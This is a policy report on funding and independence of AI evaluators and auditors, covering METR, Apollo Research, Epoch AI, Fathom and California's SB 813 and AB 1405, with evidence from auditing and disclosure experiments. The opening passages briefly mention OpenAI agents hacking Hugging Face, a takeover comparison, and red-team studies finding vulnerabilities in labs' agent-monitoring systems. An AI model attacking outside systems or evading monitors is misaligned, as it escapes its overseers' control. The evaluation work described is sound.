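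OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI then cited METR's review when it answered questions from Congress. Representative Greg Casar called the answer insufficient because OpenAI still had not released the logs he had asked for. A company can easily cite an evaluator's report in reply to questions the report did not cover, and the evaluator has little control over that. METR at least listed what it had not examined, so Casar's staff could see how much the review left unanswered.

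The labs' power over access does not seem to have silenced the investigators. Within days, Cotra wrote on her own blog that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a much stronger claim than any in the report's main conclusions. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers whom OpenAI had relied on for the review also warned publicly that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could make such investigations harder. Painter then testified. In October METR published another study from inside OpenAI, so the relationship had survived. This evidence is limited, because a lab that wanted to punish an evaluator could wait a year, then refuse access and cite scheduling problems.

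### Checking the links to Anthropic

The critics who described an Anthropic-linked network in September 2026 included METR in it. Bass wrongly claimed that Anthropic pays METR's staff, but METR has other links to the company.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon all give METR access and free tokens. This ties METR to Anthropic's competitors as much as to Anthropic, and any pressure this creates would be to stay on good terms with all five.

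Some of METR's money comes from people who have invested in Anthropic, through Tallinn's fund and Schmidt's foundation. METR does not name Coefficient Giving, the funder that critics discuss most, among its supporters. Coefficient is a major funder of Redwood, Greenblatt's usual employer, so it is more closely linked to Redwood than to METR. Cotra worked at Coefficient for years before she joined METR, and the National Academies would ask her to disclose such a job if she had left it within the past five years. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, which fits the theory less well.

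METR also has an indirect link to Anthropic through RAND, its partner in the Audacious Project grant. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, became an Anthropic trustee. The link would matter if Matheny supervised METR's work or stood to profit from Anthropic, but nobody seems to have shown either.

METR's strongest link is with Anthropic, which the critics mostly overlooked. METR's list of publications from October 2025 to November 2026 includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring, and three of OpenAI's, or four counting the Hugging Face investigation. METR works more with Anthropic than with anyone else, probably because Anthropic publishes more risk reports and asks METR to review them. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it also means that METR would lose more by falling out with Anthropic than with any other lab.

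Two similar studies provide a rough test of favouritism. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and had found "several novel vulnerabilities". In October it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". Judging by the summaries, METR treated the two companies alike. If METR were protecting Anthropic in return for access, the March study would have been an obvious place to do so.

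Two studies are too few to settle the question, particularly since both companies had some say over publication. Critics could extend the test by comparing the wording of METR's criticisms across all its reviews, with the companies' names removed, which would be more useful than mapping personal connections again.

### Apollo Research charges for its work

Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes nearly the opposite approach to money. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks the organisations for which it works to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluation should grow into a normal industry, and that evaluators deserve payment for their labour. Its main safeguards are these:

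- It refuses work if the payment depends on the result.
- It refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of evaluations of that company.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The rule on staff is more specific than anything in METR's public summary. The rule on grants also addresses a risk that fees alone don't create, which is that a lab could reward a friendly evaluator with a generous grant for something else.

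The rule against contingent payment doesn't protect an evaluator from losing future work because of its findings. Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $500,000 a year for testing. Even if no single fee depends on the findings, a harsh report might lead the lab to hire someone else the next year, and the evaluator would lose $500,000 for each year the contract would have continued. Accounting firms have the same problem with the companies they audit. METR avoids this financial risk, but a lab that drops METR would still take away its access, just as it would take away Apollo's.

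A legislator can more easily see a conflict of interest when a company pays its evaluator than when it provides free tokens or an invitation to return for two more days, which few people would think to ask about. METR's approach is still better for advice to lawmakers, who need someone with no fees at stake in how a law defines an evaluation.

Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the charity that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Such a company can have investors, and it doesn't file the yearly return that lets the public examine an American nonprofit's finances. Apollo's norms exclude investment from the labs it evaluates but don't mention investment from individuals who own shares in those labs. METR's rules on donors have much the same gap.

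### Epoch AI's late disclosure

Epoch AI, the nonprofit that tracks AI progress, learned about disclosure from its own mistake. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch made the funding public only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

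Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke this promise or that Epoch skewed the benchmark in OpenAI's favour. The delay caused the damage, because people who had trusted the score as an independent measurement learned afterwards that OpenAI had commissioned the test.

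Epoch set aside problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so it could check whether models did suspiciously well on the others. It also promised to tell future contributors at the outset about funding and who could see their work. The separate set is the stronger remedy because it lets outsiders detect some kinds of cheating without trusting anyone's promises.

Epoch now publishes the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving has given Epoch at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. METR names many of its supporters but doesn't give the amount from each on its main funding page, so a reader can measure Epoch's dependence on a donor more easily than METR's. Epoch's list covers only donations, though, so it might omit payments for a benchmark that a lab commissions under contract,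 such as FrontierMath.

METR and Epoch jointly built MirrorCode, a programming test that METR used as evidence in its study of the four labs. METR refuses lab money but Epoch accepts it, so a legislator relying on a MirrorCode score would need to know who paid for the test as well as who was presenting the result.

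## SB 813 and the legal definition of an independent auditor

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, allows an evaluator that takes an AI lab's money to count as independent. METR refuses such payment, while Apollo Research charges labs the market price. The law requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Fathom, the nonprofit that proposed and sponsored the bill, had hoped in 2025 to become one of the certifiers it would empower.

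### What Fathom stood to gain

The best evidence of Fathom's interest comes from the legislature's own staff. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes Fathom on its first page as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", or "multistakeholder regulatory organization", the bill's first name for a private certifier. Fathom had told the staff that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify, and that it was one of them. The draft required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO. Three groups opposed to the bill wrote that perhaps no American organisation except Fathom, the bill's sponsor, could meet the requirements.

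This was the same kind of conflict of interest as Ruth Hallam's hope for audit contracts. It was more direct than Dan Hendrycks's conflict over SB 1047, because Gray Swan had promised never to be a compliance auditor. Fathom has no shareholders, but certification fees could have paid its staff and given it a good deal of power over AI companies. In its favour, Fathom told committee staff about its hopes, and senators could read about them before they voted.

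Fathom's donors are harder to identify. It says it takes no corporate money, but it doesn't seem to publish a list of the people and foundations that support it. Like similar promises from Horizon and METR, this doesn't rule out donations from an individual who owns shares in a lab. Such a donor would have had good reason to like the 2025 bill, which protected AI developers from lawsuits, but nobody seems to have shown that one paid for it.

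Some of the bill's other supporters had interests that a legislator could look up, though the official lists of supporters give only their names. Omidyar Network, which owns Anthropic shares, and Eticas, which audits algorithms, backed SB 813. A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, backed the companion bill, AB 1405. All three may have supported the bills on their merits.

### From a liability shield to a state agency

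Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, rewrote it several times. The table follows the versions and analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who chooses the certifiers | What a developer gains | Check on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A defence against most injury and damage claims | Certifiers audit their own boards and funding |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can overturn | Self-audit, plus state rules on reporting donors and fees |
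| January 2026 | A new commission whose members may not own AI companies' shares directly | No special legal protection | Self-audit; the commission may add rules |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a commission with two seats for AI businesses | An audit that courts may consider as evidence | The commission considers whether an auditor can manage conflicts |
| 24 August 2026 | A state agency alone | As in July | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company assessed |
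| Enacted text | A state agency alone | As in July | No operational or management dependence; market-rate payment allowed |

The liability protection drew the strongest objections in 2025. Under the first version, someone hurt by a certified AI system could have won damages only by proving intentional misconduct. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members earn fees from injury lawsuits, argued that courts could already consider good safety practice. Three advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down an airliner. Its developer would have escaped liability if it held a certificate and had not intended the crash.

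The protection also made Fathom's conflict more serious, because it would have made certificates valuable. For example, a developer with a 1% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit has an expected annual loss of $5 million. A certificate that removed four-fifths of that risk would be worth up to $4 million a year to the developer, regardless of its effect on safety.

Committee staff also warned that certifiers competing for clients have a reason to lower their standards, which staff called "an inherent conflict of interest". They pointed out that each certifier would check its own independence and report the result. The technology trade associations, by contrast, complained that industry might have too little say in how the certifiers worked. McNerney softened the protection to a presumption and added the rules on donors, but kept the self-audit. The bill then stalled in the Senate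 Appropriations Committee until January 2026.

The January version removed the legal protection and had the strictest rules for the commissioners who would choose the certifiers. They could not work for an AI developer, own shares in AI companies except through funds, or take a job with a certifier within a year of leaving the commission. The Senate passed it 31 to 7. TechNet, a trade association, now complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives, which was true because the legal protection had been the main incentive.

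By June the commission had two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, and the bill no longer banned members from owning shares. A company's representative is openly partial, so a ban made little sense for those two members. But the academic member and the civil society member no longer had to give up their shares either. Encode, the group that had sponsored SB 1047, objected that the governor would appoint almost all the members. In response, McNerney gave the legislature two of the seven appointments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

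The commission was dropped in August. Assembly staff had estimated that it would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the state's technology department had warned that its work would overlap with SB 53. The enacted law gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria by 1 January 2028. Industry still has a role, because the agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency must also consult auditors "as appropriate". The law does not require any of these people to declare their interests, so an organisation could help to write the criteria and then apply under them.

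Fathom's part in the bill also became harder to see. The Senate's January analysis named Fathom as the bill's source, but its August analysis named McNerney instead. The Assembly's August analysis of the same text still called Fathom the sponsor. Neither August analysis mentioned that Fathom had once hoped to be a certifier.

Fathom's hope of becoming an IVO may have shaped its advice. The 2025 draft looks bad because it combined a valuable certificate with few sellers. But Fathom kept supporting the bill after it lost the liability protection, and the final version doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. An organisation mainly interested in fees would have had much less reason to continue, though it might still have expected demand from elsewhere. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft bill that would make large developers hire federally licensed IVOs, and an Ohio bill used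 the same idea. It is unclear whether Fathom still wants to be an IVO.

### Two days in August

The 24 August version of SB 813 defined an independent verification organization (IVO) as an auditor without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The version published two days later removed the word "financial" and allowed payment at "reasonable market rates". The Assembly's summary of the new version still stated that IVOs had to "be financially independent", so a member who read only the summary would have thought the test stricter than it was.

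Nobody seems to have explained the change in public. One respectable reason for it is that a ban on any financial dependence might have excluded every auditor that charges for its work. The change also suited companies that would rather pay an auditor directly than have the state or a common fund do it, and auditors that want to sell to those companies. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 37 to 0. By then the Senate listed three supporters, Anthropic, Encode and Fathom, and one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, which argued among other things that the bill did too little to ensure that IVOs would be credible.

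The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells the agency to consider whether an IVO:

- manages its conflicts of interest, so that "financial relationships do not impact" its judgment
- refuses any payment that depends on the result of an assessment
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses, or on that company's affiliates
- is otherwise free from the company's control when it reaches its conclusions

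Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report covering changes to its funding sources that are relevant to its independence.

### An auditor with one big client

Suppose Ruth Hallam's employer becomes an IVO and takes in $5 million a year. Lab A pays it $3.5 million, or 70%, for seven assessments at the going rate of $500,000 each. Lab B pays $1 million for two. A donor who owns shares in lab A gives the remaining $500,000.

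Hallam finds a serious fault in lab A's newest model. If she reports it bluntly, the chance that lab A will take all its business elsewhere next year rises from 10% to 40%. The expected cost to her employer is:

(40% − 10%) × $3.5 million = $1.05 million

That is more than twice the fee for the assessment. A $50,000 bonus for a favourable result would be a small temptation by comparison, yet SB 813 clearly forbids it.

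| Arrangement | Treatment under SB 813 |
|---|---|
| Lab A offers $50,000 extra if its model passes | Forbidden |
| Lab A pays $800,000 for a $500,000 assessment | Not a market rate, if the agency can tell what the market rate is |
| Lab A supplies 70% of the auditor's income | Allowed, unless the agency decides that it affects the auditor's judgment |
| Lab A may hire someone else after a harsh report | Apparently allowed, since payment for the finished work doesn't depend on the result |
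| Lab A's share of the income rises from 50% to 70% | Perhaps not reportable, because lab A was already a source of funding |
| A donor owns shares in lab A | No specific rule; reportable only if the gift is a relevant change in funding |
| Lab A provides free computing | Unclear; a large amount might count as operational dependence |

The last row describes METR's usual arrangement with the labs. The rule on operational dependence might affect METR, but the rule on market rates would have little effect on it.

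An IVO's yearly report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation and describes changes, so a legislator who doesn't know where the IVO's money originally came from may learn little from it. The agency must publish its criteria, but the law doesn't clearly require it to publish the applications. An IVO may also redact its report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why. The 2025 rules on reporting donors and certification income would have been more useful here.

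The agency could fix much of this when it writes the criteria. It could require each IVO to publish the share of its income from each client and the shareholdings of its large donors. It could also limit the share of income from one client, but a workable limit is hard to set. With a limit of 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients, because six equal ones would each supply 16.7%. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an auditor that specialised in them would break the limit even if all of them hired it.

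### What client payment does to accountants

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for generations, so the longest record of how this arrangement works comes from accounting. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million the year before, roughly half for services other than the audit. That was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a limit on each client's share of the firm's income would not have caught the problem. The Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

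Payment can affect an auditor's judgment without open dishonesty. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described a test in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though neither client paid them and their findings could not change their pay. SB 813's firmest rule, which bans payment that depends on results, may therefore not prevent this kind of bias. But the test was hypothetical and put no reputations at stake, while a real auditor can lose a great deal by approving bad accounts, as Andersen did.

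When Congress reformed auditing in 2002, it still let companies pay their own auditors but added other protections. Auditors of listed companies are barred from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Independent directors, not executives, hire the auditor, and a public board inspects its work. Under accountants' international code of ethics, a firm that gets more than 15% of its income from one listed client needs an outside review of its audit after two years and normally has to resign after five.

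An AI lab has more power over its auditor than a listed company does. A company that dismisses its financial auditor must find another, and in the United States it must disclose any recent disagreement with the old one. Under SB 813, a lab that dislikes an IVO's findings can drop the IVO, hire nobody and say nothing. Requiring labs to announce when they change or drop an IVO, and why, would be a small burden and would make it less risky for an auditor to write a harsh report.

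### AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813, according to CIO Dive. Its rules on independence are more detailed. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells audits of whether a company's AI controls meet state law must be on a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which sets these limits:

- Auditors may not have an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence.
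- They may not audit systems or controls that they designed or ran themselves.
- Nobody may seek a job with a company while auditing it.
- People who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may not work on its audit.

Payment also gets more careful treatment. Reasonable pay for an audit does not "by itself" count as a forbidden interest, so the agency could still object to pay combined with other facts, such as the lab providing 70% of the auditor's income and being able to end the contract each year. But Hallam's employer might avoid the register, because it applies to audits of legal compliance, which SB 813 explicitly does not require an IVO to perform. An IVO that only tested models for dangerous abilities could apparently operate under the weaker rules alone.

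AB 1405 also has gaps. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text has no such bar, so an auditor could apply to work at a lab within days of auditing it. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's code, which gives large accounting firms a familiar route into the market. The Business Software Alliance and other trade associations opposed the bill, partly because AI auditing lacks standards and a framework for professional conduct. That description is fair, but several of the same groups also opposed SB 813, which was meant to help create such a framework. They wanted California to use national and international standards instead.

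Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, which neither Californian law does. The first audits are due in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's criteria for IVOs are due at the start of 2028, so designation as an IVO in California could help an auditor win work in Illinois.

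The Illinois law relies on disclosure. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit and describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. Hallam would have to declare her shares in lab B if she audited that lab, but her employer might describe its procedures without stating that lab A supplies 70% of its income. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the full report, but the public gets only a high-level summary from the developer.

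OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) all supported the Illinois bill. AVERI is a nonprofit that studies and promotes outside audits of AI companies. Its founder is Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher on the EU's scientific panel. His old job doesn't obviously favour either side, since OpenAI supported the law even though it costs the company money. AVERI has a clearer interest, because it exists to make audits standard practice. A law that requires them makes its research more important and probably easier to fund, even if it never sells an audit.

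AVERI has also named Fathom and Coefficient Giving among its early funders. A legislator who heard both AVERI and Fathom support outside verification might have counted them as two independent opinions. The two organizations may well have reached that view separately, but Fathom's grant to AVERI was worth mentioning to the legislator.

### Anthropic's proposal for evaluators

Anthropic published a more ambitious plan in June 2026, which the Assembly committee quoted at length. Large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator that had no financial interest in the company and whose reviewers had no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, test the most capable models and publish its own review. It could generally publish what it liked as long as it protected confidential information, and this would include complaints about how the company had treated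 it. METR did not have this freedom in its report on the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could remove non-public material.

Anthropic also recommended government or pooled funding, so that evaluators could remain "financially independent of any given developer". Two months later it supported SB 813, which had just dropped its financial independence requirement. In its letter, Anthropic called the bill a "simple but important step" and said more work remained, so the two positions are compatible. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked for the requirement to be removed.

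The company has an interest in its own plan. It already asks outsiders to review its risk reports, so a duty to do so would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that doesn't. Like Anthropic's own safety policy, the plan would probably count an evaluator as independent even if the company's employees funded it.

Pooled funding would still remove most of Hallam's problem. If five labs each paid $1 million a year into a fund, and the fund paid her employer $5 million regardless of its findings, her employer would lose no money by writing a blunt report on lab A. This works only if someone other than lab A assigns the evaluator, because if lab A could choose, her employer would still lose the work by annoying it.

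## Evidence on whether funding and disclosure change advice

METR's ban on lab money makes sense only if payment can distort an evaluator's judgment. Public declarations of interests, like those of the EU's scientific panel, help most if readers can correct for the ties they disclose. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though mostly in studies of drug trials, doctors and paid volunteers.

### Drug trials and soft drinks

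Medicine has the most evidence on funding, because reports of drug trials usually name the funder and many trials address similar questions. In 2017, Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues. The review combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

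Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a drug worked, one would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

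The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding (concealing who receives the real treatment), so poor methods don't explain the gap. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results. A reader who followed the advice to "judge the work, not the funding" and checked only the methods would have missed the difference.

Advice to a legislator resembles a literature review, whose authors decide which studies to count and how to weigh them. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, examined 17 reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Two researchers who didn't know the reviewers' ties classified the reviews' 18 conclusions. Reviewers with ties to the food industry concluded that the evidence did not establish a link in five of six cases, compared with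 two of the other twelve.

That makes reviewers with industry ties five times as likely to find no clear link, but with so few reviews the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.3 to 19. The one tied review that did find a link was connected to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which presumably had little to gain from defending soft drinks. Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks show a similar pattern. *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020), which fixed a misprint in their earlier paper, reports favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews by authors with conflicts of interest and in one of nine by authors without.

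### Did the money change anyone's mind?

These comparisons can't answer that question, because funders choose whom to fund. Suppose 100 think tanks are evenly split over compulsory AI audits, and a foundation that favours audits funds 20 of them, 18 of which already support audits. Even if no think tank changes its position, 90% of the foundation's grantees support audits, compared with 40% of the other think tanks (32 of 80). Grantees are then 2.25 times as likely to support audits, a larger ratio than Cochrane's.

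Drug companies also choose what to test, and they may mainly fund trials of products they have good reason to think will work. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether the independent researchers on soft drinks might have been the biased ones, but thought it unlikely, partly because the largest and best trials in children later supported a link between soft drinks and weight gain. Legislators seldom get a comparable test of who was right about an AI bill.

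One way to separate selection from influence is to follow the same organisation before and after a gift. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues did this in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021) for American federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, so the researchers could compare what 892 large companies and 11,002 nonprofits had written. They matched the comments to grants from the companies' charitable foundations.

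A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money in the previous year. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely just after a donation than at other times. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to the donor's comments than to those of other companies. The first two results come from comparing each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time, so a long-standing agreement between the two can't explain them.

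Selection could still explain these results if companies gave money to nonprofits just when the two agreed about a coming rule. Bertrand and colleagues doubted that companies could target their donations that precisely, but they couldn't rule it out. Some of the cases they cite do look like influence. After Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and instead called the evidence "unclear".

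An experiment can avoid the problem of selection. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore assigned auditors to imaginary clients, so no client could pick a sympathetic auditor, and the auditors still leaned towards their clients. Although the test was hypothetical, it is better evidence than any count of grants that a working relationship can bias judgment.

Selection can also mislead legislators. If the foundation's grants let each of its 20 think tanks testify three times as often as the others, supporters of audits would give 86 of every 140 statements, or 61%, even though think tanks are evenly divided on audits. Bertrand and colleagues make a similar point about regulators, who may misread a nonprofit's decision to comment if they don't know who paid for it.

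Congress seems to respond to diversity among a bill's supporters. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study by Lorenz of bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, which found that committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters had diverse interests. The size of the coalition and its members' campaign donations made no apparent difference. A funder can therefore gain a good deal if its grantees look unrelated, even if each is sincere.

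But most corporate giving probably has nothing to do with policy. In an earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of it may be politically motivated. Although that equals about a third of what companies spend on federal lobbying, it is a small enough share of giving that a grant on its own is weak evidence of an attempt to buy support.

### The coin-jar experiment

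Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, but a well-known experiment provides evidence against it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of jars of coins with an adviser's help. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details.

The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. The experimenters paid listeners for accurate guesses. They paid some advisers for their listener's accuracy too, but paid others more if the listener guessed too high. For half of the advisers with this conflict, the experimenters disclosed it in large bold type under the suggestion.

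The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

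Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers whose conflict was secret gave estimates about $3 above their private ones, while those whose conflict was disclosed went about $7 above. Cain suggests two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The three researchers later tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

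Disclosure raised the suggestions by $4.00, and listeners adjusted too little for the increase. The gap between suggestion and guess widened by only $2.47, a change that could have been due to chance. The increase in listeners' errors was statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

One flaw in the experiment, which its critics could emphasize more, is that almost everybody undervalued the coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed listeners closer to the truth. Listeners with an adviser whose conflict of interest was undisclosed did about as well as those with an honest one. The average guess in the disclosure group was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off than in the other groups.

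Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each listener kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so the adviser had a reputation to lose. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,394. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. This time listeners discounted conflicted advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the first study.

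Vague warnings may have no effect. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the person making the suggestion was trying to push their answer in a particular direction, and others that the person might be. Neither warning significantly reduced the effect of the suggestion. A note on a think tank's website that it "receives support from a range of donors" probably wouldn't reduce the influence of its advice either.

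### Pressure to go along with the adviser

People may also follow advice that they have stopped trusting. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair advised the other on which of two lotteries to enter. One lottery had plainly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Most advisers won a prize only if the other person chose the worse lottery.

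When these advisers disclosed their interest, 76% of people chose the worse lottery, compared with 42% when they didn't. People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it and more obliged to help the adviser. The effect remained in a second experiment with larger prizes, where 75% chose the worse lottery with disclosure and 30% without it.

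People felt less pressure to follow the advice when the warning came from somebody other than the adviser. In a third experiment, 75% chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 53% when they read about it in their instructions without the adviser knowing. The pressure also weakened when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

This is a reason to prefer a form that the committee publishes to a spoken disclosure at the start of a meeting. If Ruth Hallam tells a senator that her employer hopes to sell audits, the senator might feel awkward about opposing audits in front of her. A staffer who reads the same fact the night before avoids that awkwardness. Committee votes are public, though, so Hallam will still find out whether the senator took her advice.

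### When disclosure helps

Disclosure worked better in some experiments on doctors. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American physicians summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in the rigour of the trial and in whether they named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or no funder. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* reports that the doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. When trials were equally rigorous, the doctors trusted those funded by a company less and were less willing to act on them.

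These readers used the disclosure, but they also discounted the rigorous trials. That can be reasonable, because a summary doesn't show whether a company withheld data or left other trials unpublished. The Incidental Economist points out that nobody knows how large the discount should be, and that other funders may also have interests.

Other doctors hardly reacted to disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found no link between disclosure of industry funding and how they judged a trial of a fictitious drug. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. The Dutch psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received company funding found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. If legislators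 behave similarly, those with industry ties may be the least suspicious of industry advice.

A correct discount needs more than the fact that a tie exists. Suppose a legislator thinks that an audit bill is as likely to be workable as not. An adviser with no ties endorses 80% of workable bills and 20% of unworkable ones. Hallam, whose employer would sell the audits, endorses 90% and 50%. If Hallam endorses this bill, the chance that it is workable becomes:

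0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%

The same endorsement from the adviser with no ties would raise the chance that the bill is workable to 80%, so Hallam's support deserves some weight, but less. If she calls the bill unworkable, the chance falls to 17%, compared with 20% if the other adviser does. Her criticism deserves slightly more weight because it goes against her employer's interest. Doctors who discounted everything with a company's name on it would miss this difference.

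The legislator also needs to know in which direction the tie biases the advice. Listeners in the coin-jar experiment knew that their adviser wanted a high guess and still corrected poorly for the bias. When a funder owns shares in a lab, even the direction of the bias may be unclear.

Outside the laboratory, advisers have reputations to protect and rivals to compete with. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm from disclosure in some experiments. They are sceptical that these results apply to ordinary life, because in such experiments it is unusually obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas most bias is harder to see. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory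 disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Nonprofits do compete for legislators' attention, but legislators can rarely check the advice they receive as easily as one can count the coins in a jar.

Disclosure has uses that these experiments don't measure. A journalist or an opponent may check a claim more carefully after learning who paid for it, and an adviser may give up an interest to avoid having to disclose it. Cain warns that people also make an effort to avoid the duty to disclose. House witnesses can do so easily by testifying as individuals, because they then don't have to list their employers' grants.

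### Studies of AI research

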